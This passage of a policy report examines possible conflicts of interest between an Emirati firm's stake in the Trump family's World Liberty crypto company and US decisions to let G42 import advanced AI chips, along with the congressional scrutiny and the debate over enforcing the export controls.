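| 31 January 2026 | The press reveals the World Liberty stake | |
| 10 July 2026 | | Commerce lets G42 import chips without a licence |

### What the two sides say

The White House denies any connection between the stake and the chips. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage and that "There are no conflicts of interest", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the President has no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. Trump told reporters on 2 February 2026 that he did not know about the sale and that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake*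 (2026).

World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link to the chip decisions "100% false". He said the company sold the stake because it needed capital to grow, and that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff played a role. A person close to Witkoff told reporters that Witkoff took no part in the G42 negotiations but was briefed on them.

World Liberty's lawyers also defended the payment in USD1, telling two senators in May 2025 that the parties would otherwise probably have settled in a foreign currency, most likely Emirati dirhams, and that the stablecoin had therefore kept the deal in dollars. That gives Americans a reason to like the result, but it does not explain why MGX trusted $2 billion to a token about two months old.

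The Emirati side has said much less. G42 did not immediately answer Fortune's questions about the stake. Democratic senators Warren and Merkley (2025) asked MGX and Binance whether they had chosen USD1 to win favour with the President, and gave them until 24 June 2025 to reply. No answer from MGX is publicly known.

### What the timing shows

The dates show a serious conflict of interest, whether or not anyone traded favours. Sheikh Tahnoon wanted chips that only the American government could approve. A company tied to him paid the incoming President's family, and both parties kept the deal secret while officials decided on the chips. An official who objected to G42's licence would unknowingly have opposed a business partner of the President's sons.

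The law offers little protection here. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to the President. For other officials, it covers their own finances and those of a spouse or minor child, but not those of adult children such as Witkoff's sons.

The timing alone does not show an exchange, because the administration had other reasons for most of these decisions. It wanted to sell American chips widely and had Emirati promises of $1.4 trillion in investment. Ending the Diffusion Rule helped many countries, and Commerce approved chips for a Saudi company on the same day it approved G42's. The Senate Democrats' list of ten "policy actions" is also padded. The tenth is G42's announcement of its own compliance system, and several others mainly helped Binance or foreign investors in general.

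The July 2026 rule is harder to explain as general policy, because Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the UAE's new export group, as Freifeld reported. The UAE's help in the war against Iran is a plausible reason for the difference. By July, though, nobody in the administration could claim not to know about the stake. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the President's financial disclosure had just shown a gain of $263 million from the deal.

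CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal* reports that a New York Times investigation in September 2025 found no evidence of an explicit quid pro quo, but the newspaper published it four months before the World Liberty stake became public. An investigator would need evidence such as a message linking the chip policy to World Liberty, or sworn testimony from someone present, to establish an exchange. Officials could rule one out by showing that they had settled the chip policy for other reasons before anyone in the President's circle took an interest.

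### What Congress has asked for

Nearly all the scrutiny of World Liberty has come from Democrats. They have been in the minority in both chambers of Congress throughout, so they could send letters but not issue subpoenas. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, signed most of the letters.

In 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Senator Jeff Merkley wrote to World Liberty, then to MGX and Binance. Later that year she and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked acting inspectors general to investigate the roles of Witkoff and Sacks. In February 2026 she and Senator Andy Kim asked the Treasury Secretary whether CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, needed to review the World Liberty stake, according to Reuters (2026). The case for a review is stronger than it would be for MGX's stake in Anthropic, because the World Liberty investor bought 49% and G42's chief executive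 joined the board. CFIUS would probably have jurisdiction if those rights amounted to control, or if World Liberty held enough sensitive data about Americans. But the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the committee, is another official the President can fire.

On 23 June 2026, five senior Democrats asked the Republican chairmen of five Senate committees and subcommittees to hold hearings where officials would explain under oath what they had known about the payments, and when. On 10 July, Democratic leaders were still asking for hearings.

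These efforts produced few new documents. World Liberty's lawyers sent the letter about dirhams, and the President filed the annual financial disclosure that the law requires. The Senate Democrats' report rests mainly on newspaper investigations. A private lawsuit may have revealed more. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the company, reports that World Liberty had to file a supplementary disclosure in August because the billionaire Justin Sun had sued it.

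Republicans have shown much more interest in where the chips go than in the President's finances. A Republican committee chairman raised G42's Chinese ties in 2024, and several Republican senators have since worked with Warren on export controls. Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) lists three bills:

- The GAIN AI Act, with Jim Banks of Indiana, would make chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern. Warren counts the UAE among these. The Senate passed an early version in October 2025 as part of a defence bill.
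- The Chip Security Act, with Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would have the Commerce Secretary require security mechanisms for exported chips.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act, also with Banks, is meant to keep advanced chips away from China's military and surveillance agencies.

The Chip Security Act matters most for enforcement in Abu Dhabi, because it could turn G42's voluntary chip tracking into a legal duty.

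On 23 July 2026 Warren also used a statutory power to demand information from BIS about its failure to enforce chip controls on China, according to a later letter about staffing that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and they plan to investigate the Trump family's cryptocurrency business when they take over in January, according to *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026), from the left-leaning outlet Raw Story. Their committee chairs can then subpoena World Liberty's board papers and call Commerce officials to testify. They will have much more trouble getting records from MGX or Sheikh Tahnoon, who are outside the reach of American courts for most purposes. The White House could also spend months or years fighting requests for its own papers.

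### Does partnership keep the UAE within American rules?

Supporters of the partnership argue that a country that depends on American chips has to follow American rules, and that one Washington turns away will look to China. The Commerce Department made a version of this case in July, when it praised the UAE's export controls and said the new rule would give trusted companies secure access. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

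Warren and Senate Foreign Relations Committee Democrats argue in *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Reports of Trump Family Bribe* that technology has leaked through the UAE to China before and that advanced chips could follow. FDD, a think tank whose politics are usually far from Warren's, also worries about weak enforcement. In June, FDD (2026) cited New York Times reporting that the Chinese military had sought advanced Nvidia chips before and after the United States restricted them. This shows strong demand for smuggled chips and a gap in enforcement somewhere, but not that any chips came through Abu Dhabi.

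Supporters of partnership have the better evidence that it can change what the UAE does. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American chips. The United States has also kept its power to tighten the rules. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set new restrictions on chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres must now check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The Commerce Department also threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. These measures should close much of the gap that the July rule left, although recommender systems for online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

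The critics are more convincing on enforcement. BIS has few people to check G42's customers, and it would rely heavily on G42's own records. The July rule also removed an important internal check. When G42 needed a licence, security officials in several departments could object before the chips left. A former Commerce official told Reuters that there would no longer be room for that debate inside the administration. Anyone worried about G42 now has to persuade political appointees to take it off an approved list, which is much harder than delaying a shipment.

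The United States was able to require licences and keep its partnership with the UAE. It did both from November 2025 to July 2026, while G42 went on building the campus. Licensing was slow, and even chip exports to close allies took an average of 76 days to approve in early 2025. But with more staff, BIS could have shortened the wait and kept the checks, and G42 had no comparable Chinese supplier to turn to in the meantime.

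G42's licence-free status is due to expire in April 2027, three months after Democrats take over the committees. Kessler will probably have to defend any extension to chairs who can subpoena his bureau's inspection records. The supporters' case will be much stronger if those records show that the bureau visited regularly, read the usage logs carefully and asked G42 some difficult questions.
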